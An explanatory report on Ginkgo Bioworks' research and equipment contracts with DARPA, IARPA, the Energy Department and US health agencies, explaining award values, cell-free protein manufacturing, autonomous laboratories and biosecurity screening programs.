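# Ginkgo Bioworks' research contracts with DARPA and other US government agencies

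## What Ginkgo does and how US agencies pay for its research

Ginkgo Bioworks is a Boston biotechnology company that engineers microbes and other cells and builds automated laboratories. It has worked for the US government since soon after its founding in 2008. Its government customers include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military; other parts of the Department of Defense (also known since 2025 as the Department of War); the intelligence agencies; the health agencies; and the Department of Energy. They have paid it to work on making proteins and materials, countering biological threats and automating experiments. The sums attached to these awards range from $150,000 to $8.3 billion, but the $8.3 billion figure is the least reliable indicator of what Ginkgo earned.

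### The company

Jason Kelly, Reshma Shetty, Barry Canton and Austin Che, classmates at MIT, founded Ginkgo with their professor, Tom Knight, according to Bates's *Turning cells into manufacturing centers*, a profile for the National Science Foundation (NSF). Ginkgo engineers organisms by rewriting part of a cell's DNA so that the cell makes a new substance, or more of one it already makes. Yeast, for example, can be engineered to produce a perfume ingredient. Ginkgo's engineers synthesise DNA chemically instead of cutting genes out of one organism and pasting them into another, according to *SBIR-STTR-Success* (2018), a profile on the website of the federal small-business research program. That lets them build large libraries of DNA sequences, test many versions at once and base the next round of designs on the ones that work.

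For most of its history, Ginkgo sold this work as a service. Customers paid for the engineering, then made and sold the products themselves; Bates counted 49 such projects in 2020. Revenue reached $478 million in 2022, a good part of it from Covid testing. It then fell every year, to $227 million in 2024 and $170 million in 2025, according to company filings compiled by edgar.tools.

Ginkgo now wants to sell autonomous laboratories, in which robots run experiments under software control while people or AI models set the tasks. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported in August that Nebula, its own autonomous laboratory in Boston, had more than 100 robots, and that three universities had commissioned laboratories from the company under an NSF program. It had also begun work on a $47 million, 97-instrument laboratory for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre.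 Unlike in a research contract, the government is buying equipment here rather than a research result.

The switch has not yet made up for the lost business. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $20 million, down 48% from the year before, a drop the company attributed mainly to cutting back its programs. Garza (2026), in *Ginkgo Bioworks (NYSE:DNA) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.04 EPS*, reports $27.7 million for the following quarter. Ginkgo had sold its biosecurity business in April.

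### What each agency wants

DARPA says in its *12.B Small Business Technology Transfer Program (STTR) Proposal Submission Instructions* that its mission is to prevent "technological surprise" for the United States and create it for adversaries. It pays for ideas that may well fail because it expects a few successes to justify the spending. Among other things, it has wanted Ginkgo to provide a way to make protein drugs quickly and close to where people need them.

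The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, also part of the Department of Defense, has the narrower job of protecting troops and others against weapons of mass destruction. Its project with Ginkgo concerns adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the body's response to a vaccine. According to the announcement in BioSpace (2024), the project is worth up to $31 million over five years.

The intelligence agencies have their own research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Among other things, it wants tools to determine whether someone has engineered an organism and what has happened to that organism since. One of its contracts with Ginkgo is for a cellular "flight recorder", a system inside a cell that records events in DNA. The program manager, Michael Patterson, says in Ginkgo Bioworks' *IARPA B24IC Research Contract* that the work is needed because biotechnology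 is spreading fast and the intelligence agencies will have to deal with the resulting security risks.

On the health side, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for medical countermeasures, meaning drugs, vaccines and tests against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Its project with Ginkgo, worth up to $22.2 million, covers antibodies against the Ebola and Sudan viruses. In Instrument Business Outlook's *Ginkgo Bioworks Awarded Project Agreement through BARDA's BioMaP-Consortium*, one of the partners describes the goal as an efficient and cheap production process. To address drug shortages, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a newer agency modeled on DARPA, awarded Ginkgo and its partners $29 million to make essential medicines with wheat germ extracts, as reported in Salamanca Press' *Ginkgo Bioworks Teams Up with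 Partners on ARPA-H Project* (2025).

The Department of Energy's early interest in Ginkgo was in microbes that could make petrol substitutes. A later award, described in AgriTechTomorrow's *U.S. Department of Energy Awards Team Led by Ginkgo Bioworks Funding* (2023), funded work to protect ponds of algae grown for energy. The treatments under development are antimicrobial peptides, short protein fragments that kill pests in the water, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CX 029386* (2023), an environmental review form.

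Ginkgo has a separate team for all these customers. Its government website lists eleven people, five of whom have previously advised DARPA or supported its programs. That experience is useful for writing proposals to the agency, but it is not evidence of special treatment.

### Four ways to hold an award

The simplest arrangement is a direct research award, in which the agency signs with Ginkgo as the prime contractor, making it responsible to the government for the work and for paying any partners. DARPA's *Biological Technologies*, a general call for proposals, reserves the agency's right to use a procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", which is an agreement outside most of the ordinary purchasing rules. Ginkgo can count only on the money the agency has formally committed, because the agency may decline to fund later phases.

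An umbrella contract gives a company much less, only the right to compete with other approved firms for an agency's orders over a number of years. ExecutiveBiz's *Ginkgo Bioworks to Support Federal Biosecurity Via Spot on $8B DoD Contract* (2018) reports that Ginkgo won a place on such a contract in June 2018, for chemical and biological defense, with a ceiling of $8.3 billion over ten years. The ceiling is the most the Department of Defense could spend on all the firms' orders combined, not an amount awarded to Ginkgo. A firm can hold a place for the full ten years and receive little or nothing.

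Consortium projects are more like direct awards. A contracting consortium is a group of firms and universities through which an agency can award prototype projects to members faster than through ordinary procurement. Membership alone brings no money, but a project agreement comes with work and a budget. Ginkgo received both the adjuvant project and the BARDA antibody project through consortia. The $31 million figure for the adjuvant project includes program options that the agency can leave unused, so Ginkgo may receive less.

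Finally, Ginkgo can work as a subcontractor. ExecutiveBiz reported that Battelle, a large research contractor, leads a team that includes Ginkgo in IARPA's Fun GCAT program, which develops software to screen DNA sequences for threats. The prime contractor pays a subcontractor according to their agreement, and the agency owes the subcontractor nothing directly. The value of the whole program is therefore a poor guide to the subcontractor's income.

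### Reading an announcement

In July 2023 Ginkgo Bioworks (2023) announced a four-year DARPA contract "worth up to $18 million" for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with working parts extracted from cells instead of growing living cells. Spread evenly, the contract is worth at most $4.5 million a year, or about 2% of Ginkgo's 2024 revenue of $227 million.

Ginkgo does not keep all of that either, because it leads a team with Imperial College London, the company Nature's Toolbox and a consultant, Michael Feldhaus. The announcement does not list each partner's share, but an older award gives some idea of what partners can receive. In July 2010 the Department of Energy awarded Ginkgo $6,668,000 for a fuel project. ProPublica's *Grant* (2012) lists the shares: $3,587,486 for Ginkgo, $1,800,608 for the University of Washington, $1.2 million for the University of California and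 $79,906 for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Ginkgo's share was 54%. If it kept the same share of the DARPA contract, it would receive about $2.4 million a year, roughly 1% of 2024 revenue. This is a better guess than $18 million, but still a rough one, because the two projects are quite different.

DARPA also chose Leidos and Northwestern University for the same program, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Names Research Teams for Reimagining Protein Manufacturing Program*.

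An "up to" figure for a government contract is its ceiling value, the most it can pay if the agency uses every option and the company meets every milestone. Money obligated is what the agency has legally committed so far. Money paid is what the company has received, usually after sending an invoice or completing a milestone. DARPA's *Agreement Number HR0011-XX-3-XXXX*, the form it uses for some research agreements, has separate lines for the total amount and the funds obligated.

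A contract's ceiling can be much higher than Ginkgo's income from it. In September 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave Ginkgo a place on a five-year umbrella contract for emergency disease testing and data sharing, with a ceiling of $118 million. HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts, puts the potential value of the orders at $54.6 million and the money obligated at $6,932,991, or about 6% of the ceiling.

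A contract's committed and potential values are sometimes equal. In July 2020 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) bought Covid testing capacity from Ginkgo at a fixed price, without competition because of the urgency, and ProPublica's record lists both values as $6.57 million. An agency that needs something specific right away has little reason to hold money back. The two values rarely match in research contracts, because the agency wants to see how one phase goes before it funds the next. Obligations can also shrink, and a negative entry in the federal records generally means that the agency adjusted or cancelled the contract.

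Only the ceiling of the 2023 protein contract is public. How much DARPA has obligated or paid since then remains unclear.

### Federal money before 2018

An early DARPA award involving a Ginkgo founder went to the Wyss Institute, a bioengineering institute at Harvard. The institute received $3.7 million, including an option, to develop a DNA memory that would sit inside a bacterium and record its history. Pamela Silver of Harvard led the project, with Jason Kelly of Ginkgo and James Collins as co-principal investigators. The institute's announcement is undated, but the award must fall between 2009, when Harvard opened the institute, and 2014, when Collins, then a professor at Boston University, moved to MIT. The announcement includes no figure for Ginkgo's part. Ginkgo later pursued a closely related idea in the IARPA flight recorder.

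Ginkgo's own federal awards began in 2009, according to Inknowvation's *Company Profile*. Many came through the Small Business Innovation Research program, in which an agency pays a small firm to test whether an idea is feasible and, if the results look good, funds a larger second phase. In 2011, NSF gave Ginkgo $150,000 for one such project, on microbes that make an amino acid. The project's total funding eventually reached $1,464,964, according to Inknowvation's *Novel Proteolysis-based Tools for Metabolic Engineering*. NSF also paid for smaller projects on feedstock amino acids and fragrances, and NIH paid for one on plant alkaloids.

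DARPA's direct small-business award to Ginkgo followed the same pattern, with $150,000 in 2013 and another $1.75 million in 2014 for engineered microbes to fight antibiotic resistance. Reshma Shetty was the principal investigator, according to Inknowvation's *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance by Vaccinating Bacterial Populations*. This early DARPA money demonstrably went to the company, but it isn't clear that the Wyss project's money did.

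The 2010 fuel award was larger than any of these. It came from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, and ran for three years with Kelly as the contact, according to ARPA-E's *Biofuels from E. coli* (2012). Ginkgo didn't join the start-up accelerator Y Combinator until 2014, and it raised $45 million from the investment firm Viking Global in 2015, so a few million dollars of federal money probably mattered more to it in those first years than much larger contracts did later.

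Ginkgo also had a Defense Department research contract dated 15 September 2017. Good Jobs First's *Individual Entry*, in a database of Covid relief spending, lists $1,078,738 for it. That figure covers only emergency funds under a law that Congress passed in 2020, so the full contract may have been worth more. The entry shows that the department was still funding the work years after signing.

### The main awards

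The table lists the main awards with a known or approximate date. It includes a joint DARPA award with the robotic laboratory company Transcriptic, described in Strateos' *Transcriptic and Ginkgo Bioworks Selected By DARPA To Accelerate Biological Design* (2018). Adding the values would not give a meaningful total, because some are shared ceilings and others are sums for whole teams.

| Date | Agency | Purpose | Ceiling value | Ginkgo's role | Source |
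|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Department of Energy (ARPA-E) | Fuel from bacteria | $6.7 million | Prime contractor; kept 54% | ProPublica |
| Between 2009 and 2014 | DARPA | DNA memory in bacteria | $3.7 million | None as prime; Kelly was co-investigator at Wyss's project | Wyss Institute |
| 2013–2014 | DARPA | Countering antibiotic resistance | $1.9 million | Direct recipient | Inknowvation |
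| April 2018 | DARPA | Automated experiment design | $9.5 million | Joint award with Transcriptic | Strateos |
| June 2018 | Department of Defense | Chemical and biological defense | $8.3 billion, for all firms | Place on an umbrella contract | ExecutiveBiz |
| July 2020 | NIH | Covid testing capacity | $6.57 million | Direct supplier | ProPublica |
| July 2023 | DARPA | Cell-free protein drugs | $18 million | Team leader | Ginkgo Bioworks |
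| December 2023 | Department of Energy | Protecting algae | Not announced | Team leader | AgriTechTomorrow |
| February 2024 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Vaccine adjuvants | $31 million | Consortium project with a team | BioSpace |
| September 2024 | CDC | Emergency disease testing | $118 million | Place on an umbrella contract | HigherGov |
| April 2025 | ARPA-H | Medicines from wheat germ extract | $29 million | Award shared with partners | Salamanca Press |
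| November 2025 | BARDA | Antibodies against Ebola and Sudan viruses | $22.2 million | Consortium project with partners | Instrument Business Outlook |
| Under way by August 2026 | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Autonomous laboratory | $47 million | Builder | Ginkgo Bioworks |

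## Projects for DARPA and the Department of Energy

The largest DARPA award in the table is the 2023 contract to make protein drugs without living cells. Two smaller DARPA projects concern ice and automated experiments. The Department of Energy now buys whole laboratories from Ginkgo.

### Reimagining Protein Manufacturing

Many modern drugs are proteins, including antibodies, clotting factors and some vaccines. The usual way to make them is too slow for the quick, local production that DARPA wants. A manufacturer inserts the gene for the protein into cells, then tests many versions of the cells to find one that produces enough of it. Building such a cell takes weeks to months, according to Ginkgo Bioworks. The cells then grow in a tank for several days, and the manufacturer purifies the drug using a process that it develops anew for each product. DARPA program manager Michael Feasel said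 that production takes more than a year to set up (DARPA, 2023).

The 50-month program, Reimagining Protein Manufacturing, aims to cut that to a day. DARPA wants teams to start production within 24 hours and make more than 500 units a week, though it did not define a unit when it announced the program. The 24 hours begin when a team receives the DNA or RNA that encodes the protein, according to Science & Enterprise, and the process also has to work where an enemy has disrupted supplies and communications.

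Cell-free protein synthesis saves time because it doesn't require engineering a cell to make the protein. Technicians grow ordinary cells, often the bacterium *E. coli*, break them open and keep the contents. This extract still contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins. The technicians add DNA with the gene for the drug, amino acids to build the protein, nucleotides to build RNA, salts and a source of energy. An enzyme copies the DNA into RNA, and the ribosomes join the amino acids in the order the RNA encodes.

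All this takes hours, as Aw explains in *Microbial cell-free protein synthesis and its progression toward industrial use* (2026). To make a different protein, the technicians change the DNA. They can even make proteins that would poison a living cell. The 24-hour target is more realistic than it looks, because a manufacturer can do the slow steps (growing the cells, preparing the extract and freeze-drying it) long before anyone knows which drug will be needed.

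However, a finished chain of amino acids often needs further changes before it works as a drug. Cells alter many proteins after assembling them, for example by forming chemical bonds between distant parts of the chain or attaching sugars. An antibody needs those bonds to hold its shape, and its sugars affect how strongly it activates the rest of the immune system. The drug's effects may vary if the sugars differ from one molecule to the next. *E. coli* has no natural machinery for attaching human-type sugars, so an extract made from it has none either.

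DARPA therefore divided the program into two technical areas, one for the speed and yield of production and the other for these later chemical changes. Doing well in both at once is hard. Bacterial extracts have produced up to 4 grams of protein per litre, Aw reports, but they need a lot of engineering before they can attach complex sugars. Yeast is better suited to that, but the more productive of the two yeast extracts that Aw compares makes only a little over 0.1 grams per litre.

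When Ginkgo announced its contract, it named the same two weaknesses, low efficiency and inconsistent chemical changes. It planned to test improved enzymes and proteins in its automated laboratory, drawing on a collection of more than a billion gene sequences. It also wanted the process to meet the quality rules for making medicines, since drug companies could not adopt it otherwise. On Ginkgo's team, Paul Freemont leads the Imperial College group and Alex Koglin leads the Nature's Toolbox group. Michael Feldhaus, the consultant, used to run antibody discovery at the biotechnology company Adimab.

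Leidos, a defense contractor, and Northwestern University lead the rival teams. DARPA arranged for independent laboratories to check the function, stability and composition of every team's proteins. No results from Ginkgo's team appear to be public. Its four-year contract should run until about the middle of 2027, so the most demanding tests may not have happened yet.

The closest thing to a published result comes from a project Ginkgo did with OpenAI, outside the DARPA contract. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed cell-free reactions, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. They tested 29,527 different mixtures in six months. The cheapest made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier method's $698, and produced 27% more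 protein per litre.

GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this. Partway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave the model internet access and the paper describing the earlier method. Performance jumped after those changes, but how much each contributed is unknown. However, the model had suggested several of the paper's key ingredients before it was given the paper.

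For DARPA's purposes, the experiment is relevant to yield and cost but is a poor test of chemical changes, because its fluorescent test protein needs no sugars. Each reaction was only 20 millionths of a litre, and even at that volume the container greatly affected the yield. The cheapest mixture yielded about 3 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 grams per litre in the wells of the densest test plates. Smith and colleagues think oxygen supply explains the gap. A field unit making hundreds of doses would need far larger reactions, where oxygen could be a problem again.

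Aw cites reactions whose output rose in proportion to volume up to 100 litres, but few groups have gone beyond the millilitre scale. Sutro Biopharma, a drug company, has made complete antibodies in extract from *E. coli* engineered to produce more of the proteins that help antibodies fold. Purification looks like a harder problem for DARPA. Patients cannot receive the raw mixture, and a machine that makes a protein in an afternoon is of little use if it takes weeks to work out how to purify that protein. Regulators also have no quality standards specific to cell-free drugs, and Aw notes that even members of the same laboratory struggle to get consistent results.

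### Medicines from wheat germ

The health agency ARPA-H is paying Ginkgo to apply a related method to drug shortages. The two-year project, called WHEAT, began in 2025 and uses extract from wheat germ, the embryo inside the grain, instead of bacterial extract. Wheat germ is cheap and plentiful. Extracts from plants and animals also generally handle the later chemical changes better than bacterial ones, but have lower yields.

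WHEAT covers small-molecule drugs as well as proteins. Ribosomes cannot make small molecules directly, but they can make enzymes that chemically convert a simple ingredient into a drug. Aw cites a group that has already done something similar in the laboratory, running 10,953 cell-free reactions to make nine small-molecule medicines.

Ginkgo leads the project and contributes its experience with enzymes and cell-free systems. Its partners are Tritica Biosciences, On Demand Pharmaceuticals, Isolere Bio and the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, according to USP's *Wheat powered pharmaceuticals*. Between them, they are to prepare the extract, purify the drugs, measure their quality and build small production units that can make medicines where patients need them, according to Biofuels Digest's *Ginkgo Bioworks lands ARPA-H contract to develop pharmaceuticals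 from wheat*.

Most reports give the award as $29 million, but *Ginkgo Bioworks Wins Latest ARPA-H Award*, published by MLSC, a Massachusetts agency that supports the industry, gives it as "up to $29 million", so the figure is probably a maximum. The full amount would be $14.5 million a year for the whole team, about three times the yearly maximum of the DARPA protein contract.

The two agencies need different things from the technology. DARPA pays for speed because it may not know which protein it wants until an emergency begins. Hospital pharmacists usually know which drugs are running short, but many of these are cheap generics, so a wheat germ process will have to compete on cost. One project milestone is to find the most efficient wheat germ systems. No yields or costs from the project appear to be public yet.

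### Security concerns about cell-free production

Cell-free production suits a field hospital because it needs little equipment, the dried extracts keep at room temperature and nobody has to keep cells alive. Biosecurity specialists worry that the same features would help someone who wanted to cause harm. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), Liyam Chitayat and Sriharshita Musunuri point out that companies already sell kits that can make some toxins, and that no one oversees who buys them or why. The main legal safeguards are export controls and controls on DNA synthesis, which they argue the government lacks the information and the means to enforce well enough.

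They want the technology to advance, and they call for federal investment in better yields, purification and portable manufacturing, partly because China is investing heavily in the field. They also propose that sellers verify their customers and that extracts receive safety grades based on what each can make. Graded rules make sense because suppliers also sell cell-free kits to schools, and a classroom kit hardly needs the same checks as an extract that can make complex human proteins.

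The two authors go too far when they call cell-free production the preferred method for malicious actors, especially individuals and small groups. Drug companies have trouble with consistency, scale and purification, and an amateur would have more. An attacker would also still need the right DNA, which controls on synthesis could make harder to get. But DARPA and ARPA-H are paying Ginkgo and others to remove some of these technical obstacles, which will offer less protection as the programs succeed. That is a good reason to settle the rules for sellers while the technology is still hard to use.

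### Ice Control for cold Environments

Cold weather can hinder military operations. During NATO's Trident Juncture exercise, frost jammed weapons, soldiers risked frostbite, and mud from melting permafrost slowed vehicles, according to Michigan Engineering (2025). DVIDS, the US military's media service, also reports trouble with electronics. DARPA started its Ice Control for cold Environments program to find remedies in organisms that have adapted to the cold (DARPA, 2022).

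Some of these organisms limit the growth of ice. Polar fish, for example, make antifreeze proteins that stick to the surface of a small ice crystal. The crystal can then grow only through the gaps between the proteins, where its surface has to bulge outwards. A bulging surface needs a lower temperature to grow than a flat one, so the crystal stops growing until the water gets colder.

Certain bacteria instead help ice form. Clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C because its molecules seldom fall into the pattern of an ice crystal by chance. A protein on the surface of these bacteria holds water molecules in roughly that pattern, so freezing starts at only a few degrees below zero. Ski resorts already use such bacteria to make snow.

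DARPA wants molecules that can prevent or trigger freezing and control how ice spreads and adheres, according to its *Ice Control for cold Environments*. A coating that stops ice from forming or sticking would help with military weapons, aircraft and sensors, while freezing water on purpose might firm up soft ground. Teams first search for promising molecules, then develop the best ones into materials for particular military uses and test them. The second stage may well be harder, because a protein that works in a test tube also has to keep working in a paint or skin cream despite rubbing, sunlight and repeated thawing.

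In March 2024, Ginkgo announced that its contract is worth up to $6 million (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2024). Ginkgo Bioworks' *Producing Novel Proteins to Control Ice in Extreme Cold Weather Environments* lists the companies Netrias and Bolt and a consultant, Ran Drori, as collaborators. IceCycle, a separate University of Michigan project in the program, includes a search for civilian uses.

*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) lists proteins that make snow or ice among the current projects at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory. This is probably the DARPA work, which would mean it was still under way more than two years after the award. Ginkgo does not appear to have published performance figures for its proteins.

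### Synergistic Discovery and Design

The oldest of these DARPA projects, from April 2018, was about how biologists run experiments. Someone who redesigns a cell mostly has to build and test it to find out whether it works, whereas engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. Ginkgo Bioworks and Transcriptic (2018) attributed this to imprecise measurements and a shortage of laboratories that can run large-scale experiments, since a reliable model of a cell requires plenty of good data.

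DARPA gave Ginkgo and Transcriptic a joint contract worth $9.5 million to help close that gap. Ginkgo was to measure cells' DNA, the RNA copied from it, their proteins and the small molecules they make. Machine-learning software would look for patterns in the data and design new experiments, which Transcriptic's robotic laboratory in California could run day and night. The results would go back into the software. Both companies would also run experiments at their own sites and compare the results, because a finding that appears in only one laboratory may come from a quirk of its equipment.

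The companies announced these plans at the start of the work, so it is unclear from the announcement what they went on to deliver. They did not say how they would split the money. The later experiments with GPT-5 followed much the same loop, in which a general-purpose AI model designed the experiments and Ginkgo's robots ran them. DARPA was therefore paying Ginkgo to work on the idea years before the company made autonomous laboratories its main business, though the similarity does not prove that the agency's money led to the later system.

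### Laboratories for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

The Department of Energy wants microbes that can make fuels, chemicals and materials. Machines can now read a microbe's genes quickly, but biologists do not know what many of those genes do. To find out, they have to grow the microbe under many conditions and record its traits (its phenotype), including how fast it grows, which nutrients, temperature and acidity it prefers, and how long it keeps making a useful substance. Measuring these by hand for thousands of microbes would take too long, so Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Richland, Washington, has turned to Ginkgo's robots.

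Ginkgo builds its laboratories from carts. Each cart holds a robotic arm and one instrument, such as an incubator, a centrifuge or a liquid dispenser. The samples sit in standard plastic plates with rows of small wells. The arm puts a plate into the instrument, takes it out when the step is finished and places it on a track, which carries it to the next cart. Smith and colleagues describe how Ginkgo's Catalyst software schedules every step and runs many experiments at once, so one plate can be in the incubator while another is in the centrifuge. Since the carts share standard parts, a laboratory can add an instrument without rebuilding the whole line. People still prepare the chemicals, load supplies and maintain the machines.

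PNNL ordered its first system from Ginkgo in July 2025 for $4.66 million. The system handles microbes that live without oxygen, so its instruments sit inside sealed chambers in an 1,800-square-foot room. Rickey reports in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned it on 4 December 2025. According to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business, the system is to run projects for the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science program, in 2026 and open to other researchers in 2027.

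That system is a prototype for a much larger one, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced a four-year contract worth up to $47 million to help design and build it and connect its parts. Ginkgo's 97 instruments will prepare nutrients, grow microbes, process samples and analyse them with microscopes and chemical detectors. The laboratory will be able to handle microbes that cause moderate disease in people, as well as harmless ones.

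PNNL expects the automation to shorten experiments from years to months or even weeks, according to *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*, a web page by EMSL, the part of PNNL that will run the new laboratory. The data may have more lasting value, because if the robots measure thousands of microbes in the same way, researchers can train AI models to predict a microbe's traits from its genes. Todd Edwards, an automation engineer at PNNL, told Rickey that the dream is for scientists to order up what they want and have AI tools guide them to it. That depends on whether traits measured in small wells carry over to industrial tanks.

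PNNL broke ground on 20 October 2026 for a 30,800-square-foot extension, which a different contractor will build. ConstructConnect, a service that lists building projects, gives a maximum price of $30 million and a target move-in date of May 2028. PNNL plans to open the laboratory to outside scientists in fiscal year 2029, which starts in October 2028, so Ginkgo and PNNL would have about five to seventeen months to install and test everything. *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the scientists will compete for time on the instruments but will not pay for it.

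A DARPA program pays Ginkgo to look for an answer that may not exist, so even a well-run project can miss its target. At PNNL, Ginkgo must supply working machines that meet a specification from the laboratory's scientists, who will then do the research themselves. Battelle, which runs PNNL for the Department of Energy, issued the tender for the larger system, and PNNL (2024) filed it under the federal purchasing code for laboratory equipment rather than research.

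Equipment is also the bigger business. The $47 million PNNL contract averages almost $12 million a year, more than twice the yearly ceiling of the DARPA protein contract. At the sales pace Ginkgo Bioworks reported for the second quarter of 2026, the PNNL contract alone could supply about 15% of the company's revenue. Its share of any profit may be smaller, because building a laboratory requires buying a lot of hardware.

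## Biodefense contracts and the sale of the biosecurity business

Ginkgo's biodefense work for the US government began with research and later included large-scale testing. The company built a separate business around much of this work, then transferred it to another company, Perimeter, in April 2026. Two early contracts came from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, which wanted software to recognise dangerous DNA and engineered organisms.

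### Fun GCAT: screening DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. In early 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta reported making horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA. Their virus was no threat to people, but the report caused an uproar among biosecurity specialists. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the report suggested "there are risks that are present today", according to Fortune's *These DNA Cops Make Sure Deadly Viruses Don't Get Rebuilt* (2018).

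IARPA had been working on the problem since June 2017, when it started Fun GCAT (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats). Screening software at the time compared an order with a list of known threats, and experts often had to follow up. IARPA's *Fun GCAT* describes software that instead assesses which organism a DNA sequence comes from, what it does and how dangerous it is. Neural networks learn the patterns shared by sequences with similar origins and functions, then look for those patterns in new sequences.

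IARPA reports a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency over the best existing software, with stable performance even on short sequences. Researchers in the program also discovered new functions for dozens of virus genes.

Ginkgo's contribution is hard to judge because IARPA reports these results for the program as a whole. The prime contractors were Battelle, Harvard, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech. Ginkgo worked under Battelle, alongside One Codex and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Ginkgo's job was to develop algorithms that predict what an unknown sequence does and assign it a threat level, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2018). The company also had a commercial interest in the subject. It told Fortune that it did about 40% of the world's "gene printing".

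Screening tools now do well on the basic task. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology sent unlabelled test sequences to the developers of several tools. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern, and the tools disagreed partly because their developers define "of concern" differently. However, the institute based this baseline test on current screening recommendations. Fun GCAT had the harder aim of judging sequences that nobody has seen before, and a good score on the baseline test is little evidence that a tool can do this.

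### FELIX: detecting engineered organisms

IARPA's other program, Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), began in June 2018 and dealt with organisms that already exist. If an unusual virus or crop pest turns up, a government will want to know whether someone engineered it. An unfamiliar gene may suggest engineering but doesn't prove it, because bacteria often pick up genes from other species naturally.

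Ginkgo had a bigger role here, as one of six prime contractors listed in IARPA's *FELIX*. *The Quest to Identify Genetically Engineered Organisms* (Orton, 2023) reports that government laboratories tested the teams' tools in four rounds of 50 samples each. Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) describes how the evaluators made nearly 200 organisms with harmless changes, some large and some only a single letter of DNA. They mixed in natural organisms that nobody had fully sequenced before, so the teams could not look up the answers in a database.

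The first samples contained one organism each. By the last round, the samples included mixtures of up to ten organisms, along with soil and material from the guts of a cow and a mouse. The evaluators also included bacteria that had acquired genes naturally, and influenza hybrids that could not have arisen in nature because their parent strains had never circulated at the same time or on the same continents.

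IARPA dropped the weaker teams during the program, leaving four tools. Ginkgo, Raytheon and Noblis each developed software, and Draper, a nonprofit engineering company, developed a laboratory test. The agency wanted the tools to detect at least 90% of engineered organisms (sensitivity) and correctly identify at least 99% of natural ones (specificity).

| | Engineered organisms caught | Natural organisms cleared |
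|---|---|---|
| IARPA's goal | 90% | 99% |
| Individual software tools | 55–70% | Not given as a figure |
| Software tools combined | About 72% | 99% |

Berkeley Lab does not say which score was Ginkgo's. According to WIRED's *How to Detect a Man-Made Biothreat* (2022), IARPA's program manager, David Markowitz, announced in October 2022 that two of the platforms were 70% accurate. These platforms were probably Ginkgo's and Draper's, since both companies presented their results with IARPA that month.

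These scores matter most when engineered organisms are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 samples contain one. The combined software would catch about seven of the 10, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms, so analysts would have to investigate roughly 107 alerts to find seven real cases. That may be acceptable for a first check, but a single alert is not enough evidence to accuse a laboratory or a country.

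Ginkgo Bioworks (2022) describes its ENDAR software as a tool to assist trained analysts. In the same announcement, Markowitz called Ginkgo's and Draper's work "major breakthroughs". The software fell well short of IARPA's goal for detecting engineered organisms, though Ginkgo and Draper had improved considerably on earlier methods. Ben Brown, who helped design the tests at Berkeley Lab, said that nobody could do the job efficiently when the program began.

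The defense contractor Northrop Grumman was Ginkgo's partner at the start of FELIX. Machi reports in *IARPA-Funded Initiatives Could Thwart Biothreats* that the two companies planned to develop the detection tool together. The 2022 announcement credits Ginkgo and Draper but doesn't mention Northrop Grumman, and it is unclear what the partnership produced or when it ended.

IARPA has since hired Ginkgo again for the program that includes the cellular flight recorder. IARPA's *Securing a More Intelligent and Secure Biological Future* lists Battelle, Draper and Raytheon BBN among the other performers. The first phase lasts nine months and the second lasts 15, and national laboratories will again review the results.

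### A place on an $8.3 billion contract

When Ginkgo announced its IARPA work in June 2018, it also advertised its place on JE-RDAP, the Department of Defense's $8.3 billion umbrella contract. The contract covers almost all aspects of defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from research to protective equipment. Ginkgo hoped to supply the department through it with the software from Fun GCAT and FELIX, among other things.

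JPEO-CBRND is the Pentagon office that runs the contract. Its *Joint Enterprise* (2025) dates the awards to 1 November 2017, some months before Ginkgo's announcement, and lists 177 contract holders, including a tent maker and a clothing company.

After more than eight years, the department had committed $554.5 million, less than 7% of the ceiling, according to Sweetspot's contract-tracking page *JE-RDAP*. The largest recipient, Chemring Sensors and Electronic Systems, had $105.8 million. The top 15 firms together had about $512 million, leaving about $42 million for the other 162, an average of roughly $260,000 each.

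Ginkgo is not in the top 15, so it has received at most $7.5 million, the amount that went to the fifteenth firm. No order to Ginkgo appears to be public, but it may have received a small one, because Sweetspot's figures leave about 180 orders for those 162 firms.

The CDC's umbrella contract for emergency disease testing has been more useful to Ginkgo, with $6.9 million already committed. HigherGov's page on the contract, *75D30124D20079*, records only five bids. An umbrella contract is worth more to a firm when few others share it and the customer has a specific service in mind.

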